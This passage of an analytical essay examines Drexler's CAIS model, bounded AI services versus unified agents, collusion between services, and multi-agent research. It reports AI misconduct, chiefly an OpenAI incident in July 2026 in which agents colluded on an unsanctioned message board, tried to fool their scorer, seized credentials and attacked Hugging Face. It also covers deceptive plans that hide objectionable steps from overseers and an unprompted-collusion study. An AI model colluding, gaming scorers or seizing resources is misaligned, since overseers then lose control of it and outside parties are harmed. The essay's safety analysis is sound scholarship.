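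2. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs.
3. Specialised systems carry out the parts, each with a defined task, budget and authority.
4. Other systems assess the results, and people revise the plan or its aims.

This is the footbridge project on a larger scale, modeled on how institutions already work. For example, no single person understood every part of the spacecraft that reached the Moon. The essay describes intelligence as a resource people can apply rather than an entity with interests. It argues that unbounded goals come from design choices rather than from intelligence itself.

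*Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites as evidence the spread of systems that combine several models and tools, and the growing importance of orchestration. These trends support the forecast that developers would assemble AI from parts, but they don't show how independent the parts are, because one general model can fill most of the roles, including the orchestrator's. Such a system is close to a unified agent if it also keeps its own goal across tasks.

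The essay is also more cautious than the 2019 report. Drexler now presents his work as conditional analysis, in which he starts from a good outcome and works out what it would require, and he says he doesn't know which possibilities will become real. If developers built mostly unified agents, that would refute his earlier forecast but not this version of the model, whose case would then rest on the merits of the design.

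## Whether bounded services can add up to an agent

AI services are a safe alternative to a unified agent only if a very capable service stays within its task and many connected services don't pursue a goal of their own. Drexler argues that both conditions can hold. Other researchers have questioned his arguments. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also provided some evidence about what capable AI systems do when they find a way to communicate.

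### Strong optimisation as a constraint

Drexler holds that strong optimisation can make a system safer if its task is bounded, contrary to the premise behind quantilizers. He compares this to vehicle design, where optimising a car for racing leaves no room for passengers, and optimising a bus for passengers rules out a speed record.

In software, the price of carrying something unnecessary is computation. Suppose developers score a translation system on its performance minus a price λ for each unit of computing capacity. An ability that adds b points to performance and takes up r units is worth having only if

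$$b > \lambda r$$

The table applies this rule to four abilities, with invented numbers.

| Ability | Points added | Units used | Net gain at λ = 1 | Net gain at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Chemistry | 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Planning van routes | 0 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Predicting which errors the graders will miss | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Any penalty on computation, however small, leads optimisation to remove abilities that don't earn points, such as route planning. Developers who want a narrower system can raise the penalty above what computing really costs. But here a higher penalty removes chemistry, which improves the translations, before it removes the ability to fool the graders, which also earns points.

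Drexler's argument assumes that the task has limits in space, time and scope, and that the score penalises both unintended effects on people and the use of computation. A service then gains nothing by seeking effects that are remote or far in the future. Working out a strange and harmful way to do the task also takes computation, which lowers the score, and may require information that the developers left out. He therefore thinks that optimisation can prevent dangers nobody has considered, which is also the aim of a quantilizer's bound.

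The two approaches make different assumptions about the score. Taylor assumes that the score U(a) leaves out a cost c(a), about which the designers know very little. Drexler assumes a score more like

$$U(a) - \lambda\,r(a) - \hat{c}(a)$$

where r(a) is the computation used and ĉ(a) is an estimate of harmful side effects, for example from a model that predicts human disapproval. The unmodelled cost is then only the difference between c(a) and ĉ(a). If that difference is small for every action the search might find, stronger optimisation makes the service safer. If the estimate overlooks some kind of harm, Goodhart's law applies to this score as it does to any other proxy.

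Limits on the task don't solve this problem, because a service whose score ignores remote effects has no incentive to avoid harmful ones. A service that designs the cheapest possible paint could choose a pigment that poisons rivers twenty years later, since the poisoning wouldn't affect its score.

Taylor and Drexler also mean different things by optimisation. Drexler mostly means optimising the system itself, by choosing its size, training and inputs, whereas Taylor's quantilizer limits how hard a system optimises when choosing an action. Developers could optimise a bridge-design service as hard as Drexler recommends and still have it quantilize when choosing a design.

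They largely agree about the stock-market trader. In Drexler's version, the trader is a reinforcement learner with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make a bet on falling prices pay off. Drexler thinks this system is dangerous because its objective has no natural end. A service that had to sell 10,000 shares by four o'clock would have far less to gain from such a scheme.

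### Why the time limit matters

Even a goal that sounds narrow can justify enormous effort. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky noted in a conversation around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could usefully turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that the argument for instrumental subgoals concerns agents whose final goals are about the future, and that a translation system has no such goal.

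Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after months of conversations with Drexler, asked what would happen if a service found that it could seize many more resources for its bounded task. Declining would be irrational by the service's own utility function, but going ahead would seem unsafe. Rohin Shah, a researcher who had summarized Drexler's report, answered that the service would go ahead. He hoped that a time limit would make this harmless, because the service could not seize and use many resources before its time ran out.

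A time limit is different from a limit on how much the service can achieve. A service that needs only one correct answer could always use more computers to become slightly more certain of it. But if nothing after the next hour affects its score, it has to account for the time it would take to get those computers.

Suppose that acquiring more computing power takes s hours, during which the service does nothing else, and that afterwards it works m times as fast. With T hours available, the detour pays only if m(T − s) is greater than T, which means

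$$T > \frac{m\,s}{m-1}$$

If the detour takes 10 hours and doubles the service's speed, the break-even point is a task that would otherwise take 20 hours. A route planner with ten seconds to answer would gain nothing, but a service managing a month-long project would. More capable systems would also need less time for the detour. If it took six minutes, it would save time on any task longer than twelve minutes, so a deadline that is safe for one generation of services may not be safe for the next.

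A penalty for using computation could cancel the gain on longer tasks. But the penalty would have to cover computers the service had taken from others, which might not appear in its developers' records.

### Why a group of agents need not act as one

Drexler says that people discussing AI safety informally have widely assumed that a system of rational AI agents would behave like a single, more powerful agent. He thinks the case for this is extremely weak.

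Drexler starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These conditions are so easy to meet that even a program that does nothing meets them. So does a program that acts only once, since it makes no second choice that could conflict with the first. A service can therefore be perfectly rational and draw on superhuman knowledge while its utility function covers only the sentence it is processing.

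A group of rational services may not meet the conditions. Suppose three services rank designs for the town's footbridge, one by cost, one by appearance and one by durability.

| Ranked by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Steel | Timber | Concrete |
| Appearance | Timber | Concrete | Steel |
| Durability | Concrete | Steel | Timber |

By two votes to one, the group prefers a steel bridge to a timber one, timber to concrete, and concrete to steel. No utility function can produce these preferences, because it would have to assign the steel bridge a higher number than itself.

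Services can also have opposing tasks. A critic scored on the faults it finds doesn't raise its score by helping the designer whose work it examines, and the client benefits from the conflict. A client can consult one service without consulting its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent. A fixed program can't negotiate with another program or adapt its behaviour to suit the other's purpose.

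These arguments show only that a group of services need not be a maximiser. Whether it is one depends largely on how the services' outputs are used. If ten rival services propose bridges and a program always builds the one with the highest score, the system as a whole maximises that score, even if the services compete fiercely. Drexler considers it a real concern that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally, because evolution produced powerful agents from less powerful ones.

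Groups can act as agents, as human organisations show. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that a corporation can have aims distinct from its members' and can do things none of them could do alone. They cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their hypothesis, in which general intelligence first appears as a "patchwork" of less general agents that pass tasks to each other.

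Tomašev and colleagues expect groups of AI agents to coordinate more easily than groups of people. Agents can exchange information very quickly, a coordinator can deal with each one directly, and copies of the same model are less likely to have conflicting aims. They warn that such a group could become generally capable without anyone noticing at first, perhaps suddenly, when someone introduces a better coordinator. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.

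A large system of services would tend to do some of the things that an agent would pursue as instrumental subgoals, even if the system contained no agent. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. People keep software that is useful and scrap software that breaks, so useful, reliable software persists. Useful services attract money and hardware, and competition between developers improves the technology. The world economy already has all of these tendencies, and few people would say that it has a will. A tropism can still cause trouble, for example if so many businesses depend on a service that nobody dares switch it off, but no planner is working to bring this about or conceal it.

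### A plan-maker and a plan-executor

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why someone couldn't connect a few services in a straightforward way and end up with a dangerous agent. Shah replied with an example of two services:

- a plan-maker, which works on a long-term task for an hour and returns a plan
- a plan-executor, which takes a partly completed plan and carries out the next step.

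Each service has a bounded task, and together the services could attempt almost any project. Shah at first claimed that the combined services would have no instrumental subgoals.

Dai disagreed. If someone asked the plan-maker for a way to cure cancer, the one-hour limit would not stop it from returning a plan that caused human extinction or deceived anyone who might interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone who wanted results quickly might remove the features that make plans readable to people and have the plan-maker write directly for the executor.

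Shah conceded the point. The subgoals would be in the plan rather than in the service that produced it, and they could get there just because they make success more likely. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of working if nobody interferes, but people who understood it would halt it half the time, so its overall chance of success is 30%. A version that hides the objectionable part keeps the 60% chance, so a service scored on the predicted chance of success will return the deceptive version. It would do so even though its task ends when it delivers the plan and it gains nothing from what happens later.

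Drexler's method for keeping advice honest would help here. It scores a proposal assuming the client accepts it. Both versions would score 60% assuming nobody halts them, so hiding part of the plan would not raise its score. The method would not remove subgoals that help whether or not anyone is watching, such as acquiring laboratories by fraud.

The executor provides little protection because it handles one step at a time. Each step may look ordinary, like the daily purchases of tin that together corner the market.

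Shah still thought this arrangement differed from a unified agent in an important way, because the plan passes from one service to the other, and people can inspect it or check it with a model of human approval. A unified agent might keep its plans hidden internally and resist any change to its goal. He found it hard to say exactly why the problem seemed easier in this form, and he agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept them. On this account, the pair is safe because the plan can be checked, and the limits on each service help only by making that check possible.

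### An orchestrator with a long-running task

In CAIS, an orchestrator would monitor long projects and revise their plans as results come in. Ngo doubts that developers could keep it as bounded as other services. To combine services for arbitrary tasks, it would need superhuman planning ability and a broad understanding of the world, and probably arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the period over which a reinforcement learner's rewards count, so a system trained on hour-long episodes gets no reward for effects that appear the next day. An orchestrator trained on year-long projects would learn whatever increases its reward over a year. By the calculation above, that could include acquiring resources, and the orchestrator would be able to use all the other services.

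Ngo guesses that Drexler would want to build the orchestrator itself from bounded services. For example, one service could plan each month's work and another could assess the results, with people deciding whether to continue. Developers would then score each planner on a single month.

This helps only if a month's score doesn't depend on the more distant future, which is hard to arrange. Most of the work in a long project is valuable because of what it makes possible later. If assessors reward a planner for leaving the project in a strong position, extra money and computing power will count in its favour, even though the planner will never use them. But if they reward only what is finished by the end of the month, the planner will neglect work that later stages depend on. Ngo sees the real disagreement as whether an orchestrator divided in this way could compete with a unified one.

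Ngo also expects companies to take people out of the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It might then merge its services into one system with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous, and considers it more relevant than other threats.

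### Collusion between services

CAIS relies on services to check each other, and these checks fail if the services collude. For example, a designer and a critic might both hide the same flaw from a client. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile, and he lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
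| Effect of defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Similarity | They share histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposing objectives |
| Decisions | They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | They decide once and see little |
| Knowledge | They all know the situation, and know that the others do | They lack this common knowledge |

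Drexler thinks that good engineering naturally leads to the conditions in the right-hand column. Clients get better answers from several different proposers and critics, and any one of the critics could expose a deception. Developers can also use fixed programs with no memory of earlier problems, and give each one only the information it needs. He argues that adding more untrustworthy components to such a system can make its answers more trustworthy.

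Using more services could make collusion less likely to succeed. Suppose every service must take part for the collusion to succeed, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. Collusion would then succeed 90% of the time with 10 services, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000. But copies of one model would not refuse independently. If they all responded alike, collusion would succeed 99% of the time, however many copies there were.

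When collusion among only some of the agents is enough to cause harm, adding agents increases the risk. Suppose a single discovery of a forbidden way to communicate is enough. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of making that discovery, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Some collusion doesn't require communication. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. That setting has repeated decisions and visible actions, which Drexler lists among the conditions that make collusion easier.

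*Colosseum* (2026), a study of cooperative systems of AI agents, tested whether language models would collude without being told to. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and otherwise ordinary prompts, then compared the results with a control in which all agents shared one public channel. The pair gained an advantage in 58% of models, and in 79% when the prompts told the pair to maximise their joint reward. A judge's score rose by at least one point in 79% of models with such prompts but in only 11% without them. The researchers interpret the gap as evidence that unprompted collusion is more often hidden.

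The 58% result is weaker evidence of unprompted collusion than it appears. The test counted any advantage above zero, so up to half of the models could have passed by chance even if the private channel had no effect. Judging by the percentages, the sample also appears to be only 19 models. And the advantage may come from two agents coordinating better because they can talk more, without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

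### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that it intended to keep isolated from each other. METR, a research non-profit, sent a small team to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

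Each agent had the bounded task of breaking into a particular target and returning a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one began looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Along the way, agents acquired login details and the use of other people's computers. They first ran programs on Hugging Face's servers less than three days after the first message on the board. Evidently, systems this capable can still benefit from seizing resources when their time limit is a few days.

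One agent also became a central coordinator, though nobody had appointed it, and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would benefit the others. Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) that one wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective". It then tried to delay, but was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would end in its own failure. Agents that each cared only about their own score would not have behaved this way.

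They didn't behave like a single agent either. Wijk and colleagues describe recruiters pressuring reluctant agents, and coordination that sometimes turned into conflict. Activity fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators. Much of the effort was also unnecessary, because the agents had worked out how to generate the required proofs within hours but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

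The investigation has limits. The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises and could not query the main model involved. It relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those transcripts. The investigation documents the overall scale of the cooperation well, but its account of individual agents' reasons is less certain.

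The incident did not test CAIS, because the agents were instances of general models rather than a diverse set of narrow services. According to The Indian Express's *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026), one unreleased model was behind most of the activity, while a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the malicious part. The agents also had the same scorer, so they shared an objective, whereas Drexler recommends opposing ones. They made repeated decisions over several days, and the message board gave them a shared memory and common knowledge of their situation. These are all conditions under which Drexler expects collusion to be easy.

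The exception is a large number of systems, which he lists as an obstacle. Here the attack could succeed without every agent's cooperation, because an agent that refused to help did not stop the rest. A warning to people might have stopped it, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to give one, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned online explainer that quotes three agents that considered doing so. A thousand agents provide little protection if they all come from nearly the same model and none of them will report the others.

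The incident also casts doubt on Drexler's assumption that developers can control what information each system receives. OpenAI's agents got around that control through a shared tool for installing software, and this may not have been an isolated case. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, yet they used the wiki to share answers to a timed research task. The analysts think they were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face, though the analysts could see only the posts and not the agents' reasoning.

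Developers who fill every role in a system of services with the same general model would recreate some of the conditions at OpenAI. The copies would have different instructions and jobs, but they might still share a tendency to help each other. Critics based on different models, trained differently and rewarded for reporting misconduct, would be closer to what Drexler had in mind.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single agent, because people can regulate the interactions between agents without understanding an opaque mind. They propose barriers between groups of agents, with monitored gateways for messages between them. The OpenAI agents left a long written record, but oversight of it failed at a crucial moment. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's security researchers had found and cleared an earlier message board without grasping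 its significance. The company resumed the tests, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

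## Whether services can do the work of a unified agent

Safe AI services will protect people only if developers choose them over unified agents, and developers will probably choose whatever works better. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo sums up his objections to Drexler's model by arguing that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the safety problem, since each had a bounded task and enough ability to pursue it in ways nobody had authorised.

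Ngo accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He thinks services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. He has doubts about the hardest tasks, such as original research, and about how long services would stay ahead of a unified agent.

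### Whether tasks divide cleanly

Ngo gives the essay he was writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. He kept in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from reading and conversations, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would convey that understanding to one that wrote essays.

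Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part of a system does and how the parts communicate. He doesn't object to the parts themselves, since the brain has parts too. The alternative is end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final output and lets it develop its own internal divisions. Suppose developers build a speech translator from one service that transcribes and another that translates the transcript. The second service can't detect sarcasm conveyed by tone of voice, because the transcript leaves tone out. A system trained end to end could learn to use it. Ngo notes that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches in 2019, even on fairly simple tasks.

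A small calculation shows how much depends on the connections. Suppose a project has k parts, and a single agent gets each part right with probability g. Specialised services get each part right with probability s, but there are k − 1 handoffs, and each conveys everything the next service needs with probability h. The services are more likely to succeed only if

$$s^k\,h^{k-1} > g^k$$

With ten parts and g = 0.95, the agent succeeds about 60% of the time. If each handoff has a 5% chance of losing something essential, the services can match the agent only if they fail at no more than about 0.5% of parts, a tenth of the agent's failure rate. If that chance is 0.5%, they can fail at up to about 4.6% of parts. Good interfaces can therefore matter more than good specialists. Handoffs also let somebody check the work and have it redone, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

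Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. A doctor, a lawyer and a historian all have to read closely and notice contradictions. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system, and better still if that system can learn new tasks without retraining. Ngo thinks the result would be the kind of general agent that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service. This conclusion needs more argument, because a system with very broad abilities can still use them for one bounded task at a time.

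These arguments reflect a disagreement about which precedent to follow. Ngo started from evolution, which has so far produced general intelligence only in humans, who are individuals with open-ended goals. Shah preferred to start from the history of technology, in which people have mostly made progress without building agents. Ngo answered that no past technology could do every human task, whether as an agent or as a distributed system. Neither precedent is close enough to settle much, and Ngo and Shah agreed that a lot depends on how far complex tasks can be decomposed.

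### Why customers may prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader case against the "tool AI", a system that only provides information and leaves every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed such tools as a safe form of advanced AI and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it, whereas an agent with the same route-finder would drive the car.

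Gwern's economic argument is that customers want results and not advice. People use a map because they want to be somewhere, and would rather get there without driving. People also slow a process down. If they account for a share w of the time it takes, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}$$

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computing. If a person's checks take half the time, no AI system can make the process more than twice as fast. If they take 1% of the time, the limit is a hundredfold.

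People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and the players picked among them. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people contributed less, mainly by preparing openings.

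Shah thought human oversight could continue despite this pressure, at least for strategic decisions. A manager could use an AI adviser much as drivers use Google Maps, following nearly all of its directions but checking that it hasn't chosen a closed road. Since the adviser would do most of the thinking, the checks would take little time. Ngo replied that the AI system would then effectively be the chief executive, with people acting as a board of directors.

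Chess is unusually well suited to removing people from decisions, because the rules define victory exactly and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. A company's proxy utility leaves out much more of what matters, so a human check may be worth keeping even if it lowers the measured results. But competitors who drop the check will look more successful until something goes wrong. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

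### Why agents may learn better

Gwern's second argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. As a toy problem, suppose a learner has to locate the point between 0 and 1 at which the answer to some question changes from no to yes. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get within ε of the point. A learner that chooses its examples can test the middle of the remaining interval each time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an accuracy of 0.001, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand.

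Practical problems can have the same structure. A collection of random robot arm movements might contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from this collection would have nothing to imitate. A system that could move the arm could improve on its best attempt so far. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. According to Gwern, this made it about as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it superhuman.

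He extends the argument to choices inside a system, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a question, and what network design to use. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, since an agent can always become a tool by declining to act. He concedes that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can require much more computation in training.

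The proof concerns the best possible agent and doesn't show that developers can train an agent to refrain from acting when it should. Many of the other examples involve very little of the kind of agency that worries safety researchers. A network that chooses which pixels to examine is not pursuing a goal in the world, and AlphaGo acted only on a Go board. A commenter who works in high-frequency trading agreed that allowing AI only to give advice was too restrictive, but pointed out that trading programs already act on their own within tight limits. The commenter also considered picking training examples to be far from full autonomy.

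Drexler can accept most of Gwern's arguments, because CAIS was never restricted to advice. Its services can drive cars, learn by trial and error and search for better network designs. The arguments are a serious problem for purely advisory AI but less of one for CAIS, because a system can gain the advantages of acting and exploring within a task without keeping a goal of its own when the task ends.

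### Drexler's case for dividing the work

Drexler argues that agents with every ability offer no compelling practical value. People want AI systems to drive cars, design spacecraft or prove theorems, and none of these services needs all the abilities of the others. Services that build other services could meet new needs as they arose. Military and economic competition would then favor whoever had the best services, and nobody would need a unified agent to compete.

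Drexler also thinks that a general agent seems simple only because the word "agent" hides its complexity. An agent that could improve itself would need to contain the equivalent of an automated research laboratory. To be able to do any task, it would need the equivalent of a complete range of services and some way to coordinate them. If a breakthrough made all this easy to build, developers of services could use it too.

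This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that one agent must be simpler than many services, but a weaker one to Ngo, who says that training can find a good internal arrangement without anybody understanding it. Hidden complexity adds little work for developers if they never have to design it, although it makes the system harder to inspect.

Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful within a task, but he doubts that it would extend to all tasks at once. He asks what inputs, outputs and score would teach a single system both to drive well and to make witty conversation. He also argues that narrow components can make a broad system more reliable. A driving system trained only on roads would rarely see a child chase a ball, so it would do better to use a separate model of human behaviour that had learned from many settings, including playgrounds, where this is common. A system exploring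 theoretical physics could call on a specialist in mathematics instead of rediscovering the mathematics it needed.

The playground example shows that training on more than the task at hand is valuable. A single general model can be trained this way too, so the example fits Ngo's argument about shared faculties at least as well as it fits Drexler's argument about components.

Drexler replies to the objection that tasks are hard to divide by arguing that developers usually build systems by joining components that already work. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, combines speech recognition, vision and planning. The components can also be closely integrated, exchanging learned internal representations instead of ordinary text. In the translation example, the transcriber could pass on a representation of the speaker's voice along with the words. This would lose less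 information at each handoff, but people might no longer be able to read what the services exchange, and being able to inspect those exchanges is one of the main safety benefits of dividing the work.

CAIS includes an orchestrator to coordinate the services, so Drexler concludes that anyone who says an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance by doubting that it is feasible. This does little to settle the dispute with Ngo, who doubts that such coordination is feasible or efficient.

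### General models took over many narrow tasks

Ngo's argument about shared faculties has held up well, since one language model can now fill many of the roles that Drexler gave to specialised systems. Drexler had asked what training task could cover such different abilities. Predicting the next word in a huge collection of text turned out to cover surprisingly many of them, which is why he made a partial concession in 2023.

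Sharing a general model across tasks also spreads its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model costs $1 billion to train and is good enough for 10,000 tasks. That works out to $100,000 per task, compared with $1 million to build a separate system for each one. Drexler used the same reasoning to explain why self-driving cars should pool their experience, but he applied it to copies of one product, not to different products.

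Ngo reported in 2019 that many researchers expected superhuman general AI to come from training agents by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models instead acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is closer to how a tool AI learns. Training by trial and error then improved their performance on particular tasks. Gwern replies that the text largely records the behaviour of people, who are agents, so a model that predicts it learns to imitate agents. He points out that GPT-3 could play the role of an agent even though it was trained only to predict text.

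Researchers still train specialised models. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) reports that small models trained for particular tasks on explanations written by a large model outperformed larger language models with less training data. This supports Drexler's view that a focused system can be better and cheaper at its own job. But the small models depended on a general model for their training, so the result doesn't suggest that developers could have done without one.

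Developers also turned general models into agents, for the reasons Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies want agentic systems because users want them and they make business sense. The page also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example shows that the model took initiative in how it pursued an assigned goal, but not that it had a goal of its own that would have outlasted the test.

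Many products combine a general model with search engines, other programs and further copies of the model, often under an orchestrator. This could mean Drexler was right that dividing work is useful, even though he was wrong that the components need to be narrow.

### One agent against several

To find out when dividing work helps, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams. They used nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and a team had to share the number of reasoning steps that a single agent had to itself. The teams had four designs:

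- independent agents, whose answers the system simply joined together
- agents that worked under an orchestrator
- agents that discussed the task with each other
- agents that worked under an orchestrator and could also talk to each other.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the designs.

| Task | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
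|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Discussion between agents worked best for websites and office tasks, with gains of 9% and 6%. The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, so having more agents gave no general advantage.

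The researchers explain the two extremes by how the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to cover these subjects in turn and covered each only superficially. In the Minecraft tasks, which were short, each step depended on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted it. A team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could see, and only the third did any necessary work.

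Ngo's point about tasks that don't split is therefore right for some tasks and wrong for others. The Minecraft losses also come partly from the experiment's fixed designs, which made the team divide the work even when this made no sense. In CAIS, a competent orchestrator would give the whole job to one service. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that picked the best design in 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-back data, so it was much better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. They also cite earlier work in which a system chose a design for each query and got comparable results at 6% to 45% of the cost. Choosing when to divide the work could therefore avoid many of the losses.

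A second pattern favours single agents in the long run. Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If so, every improvement in the underlying model makes teams unnecessary for more tasks. The exact threshold is doubtful, however, because it comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first is not statistically distinguishable from zero. There were also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Discussion helped with office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and an orchestrator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. And as models improve, people will give them harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail more than half the time.

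Kim and colleagues calculate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, whereas a team has to coordinate by compressing what each member knows into messages. The extra tokens are one measure of the trouble Ngo expected with his essay.

Checking also made a difference. The study reported that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents whose work was reviewed by an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination. The factor for failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the error measure did not predict performance once the statistical model accounted for other features of the teams. The comparison still gives some support to Drexler's view that a separate checker is useful.

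*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al.) identifies 14 ways in which teams of language models go wrong, grouped under poor task specification, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. Human organisations have the same problems and sometimes solve them, so these failures probably don't set a permanent limit on what teams of AI systems can do.

Larger teams have more coordination to do. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because of the time they spend communicating. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 28 pairs for 8 people and 120 for 16. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents that were building applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the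 team grew to about eight agents, and then rose. The total number of tokens rose with every agent added. Token counts don't show whether larger teams produced better applications.

None of these results directly tests CAIS. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, each team consisted of copies of a single general model, so the figures above measure the value of dividing work, not of using specialists. The teams had at most four agents. Differences of a few percent on software repairs and command-line tasks mean very little, because the researchers used only 20 problems for each. The models were the leading ones of 2025 or earlier, and later models may be better at both working alone and coordinating.

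### The automation of AI research

Drexler's most testable claim is that developers would automate AI research with bounded systems before they built general agents. This matters for safety because developers could then use very capable services to help control later agents.

METR measures an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond that.

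A model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone safely for 16 hours. If a project has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, a model working without checks will complete it about 3% of the time. If someone can recognise a failed stage and have the model repeat it, the project takes ten stage attempts on average but eventually succeeds. This is a practical reason to divide long projects into bounded tasks even when a general model does all of them. The benefit shrinks as models become more reliable, and it disappears if nobody can tell whether a stage has failed.

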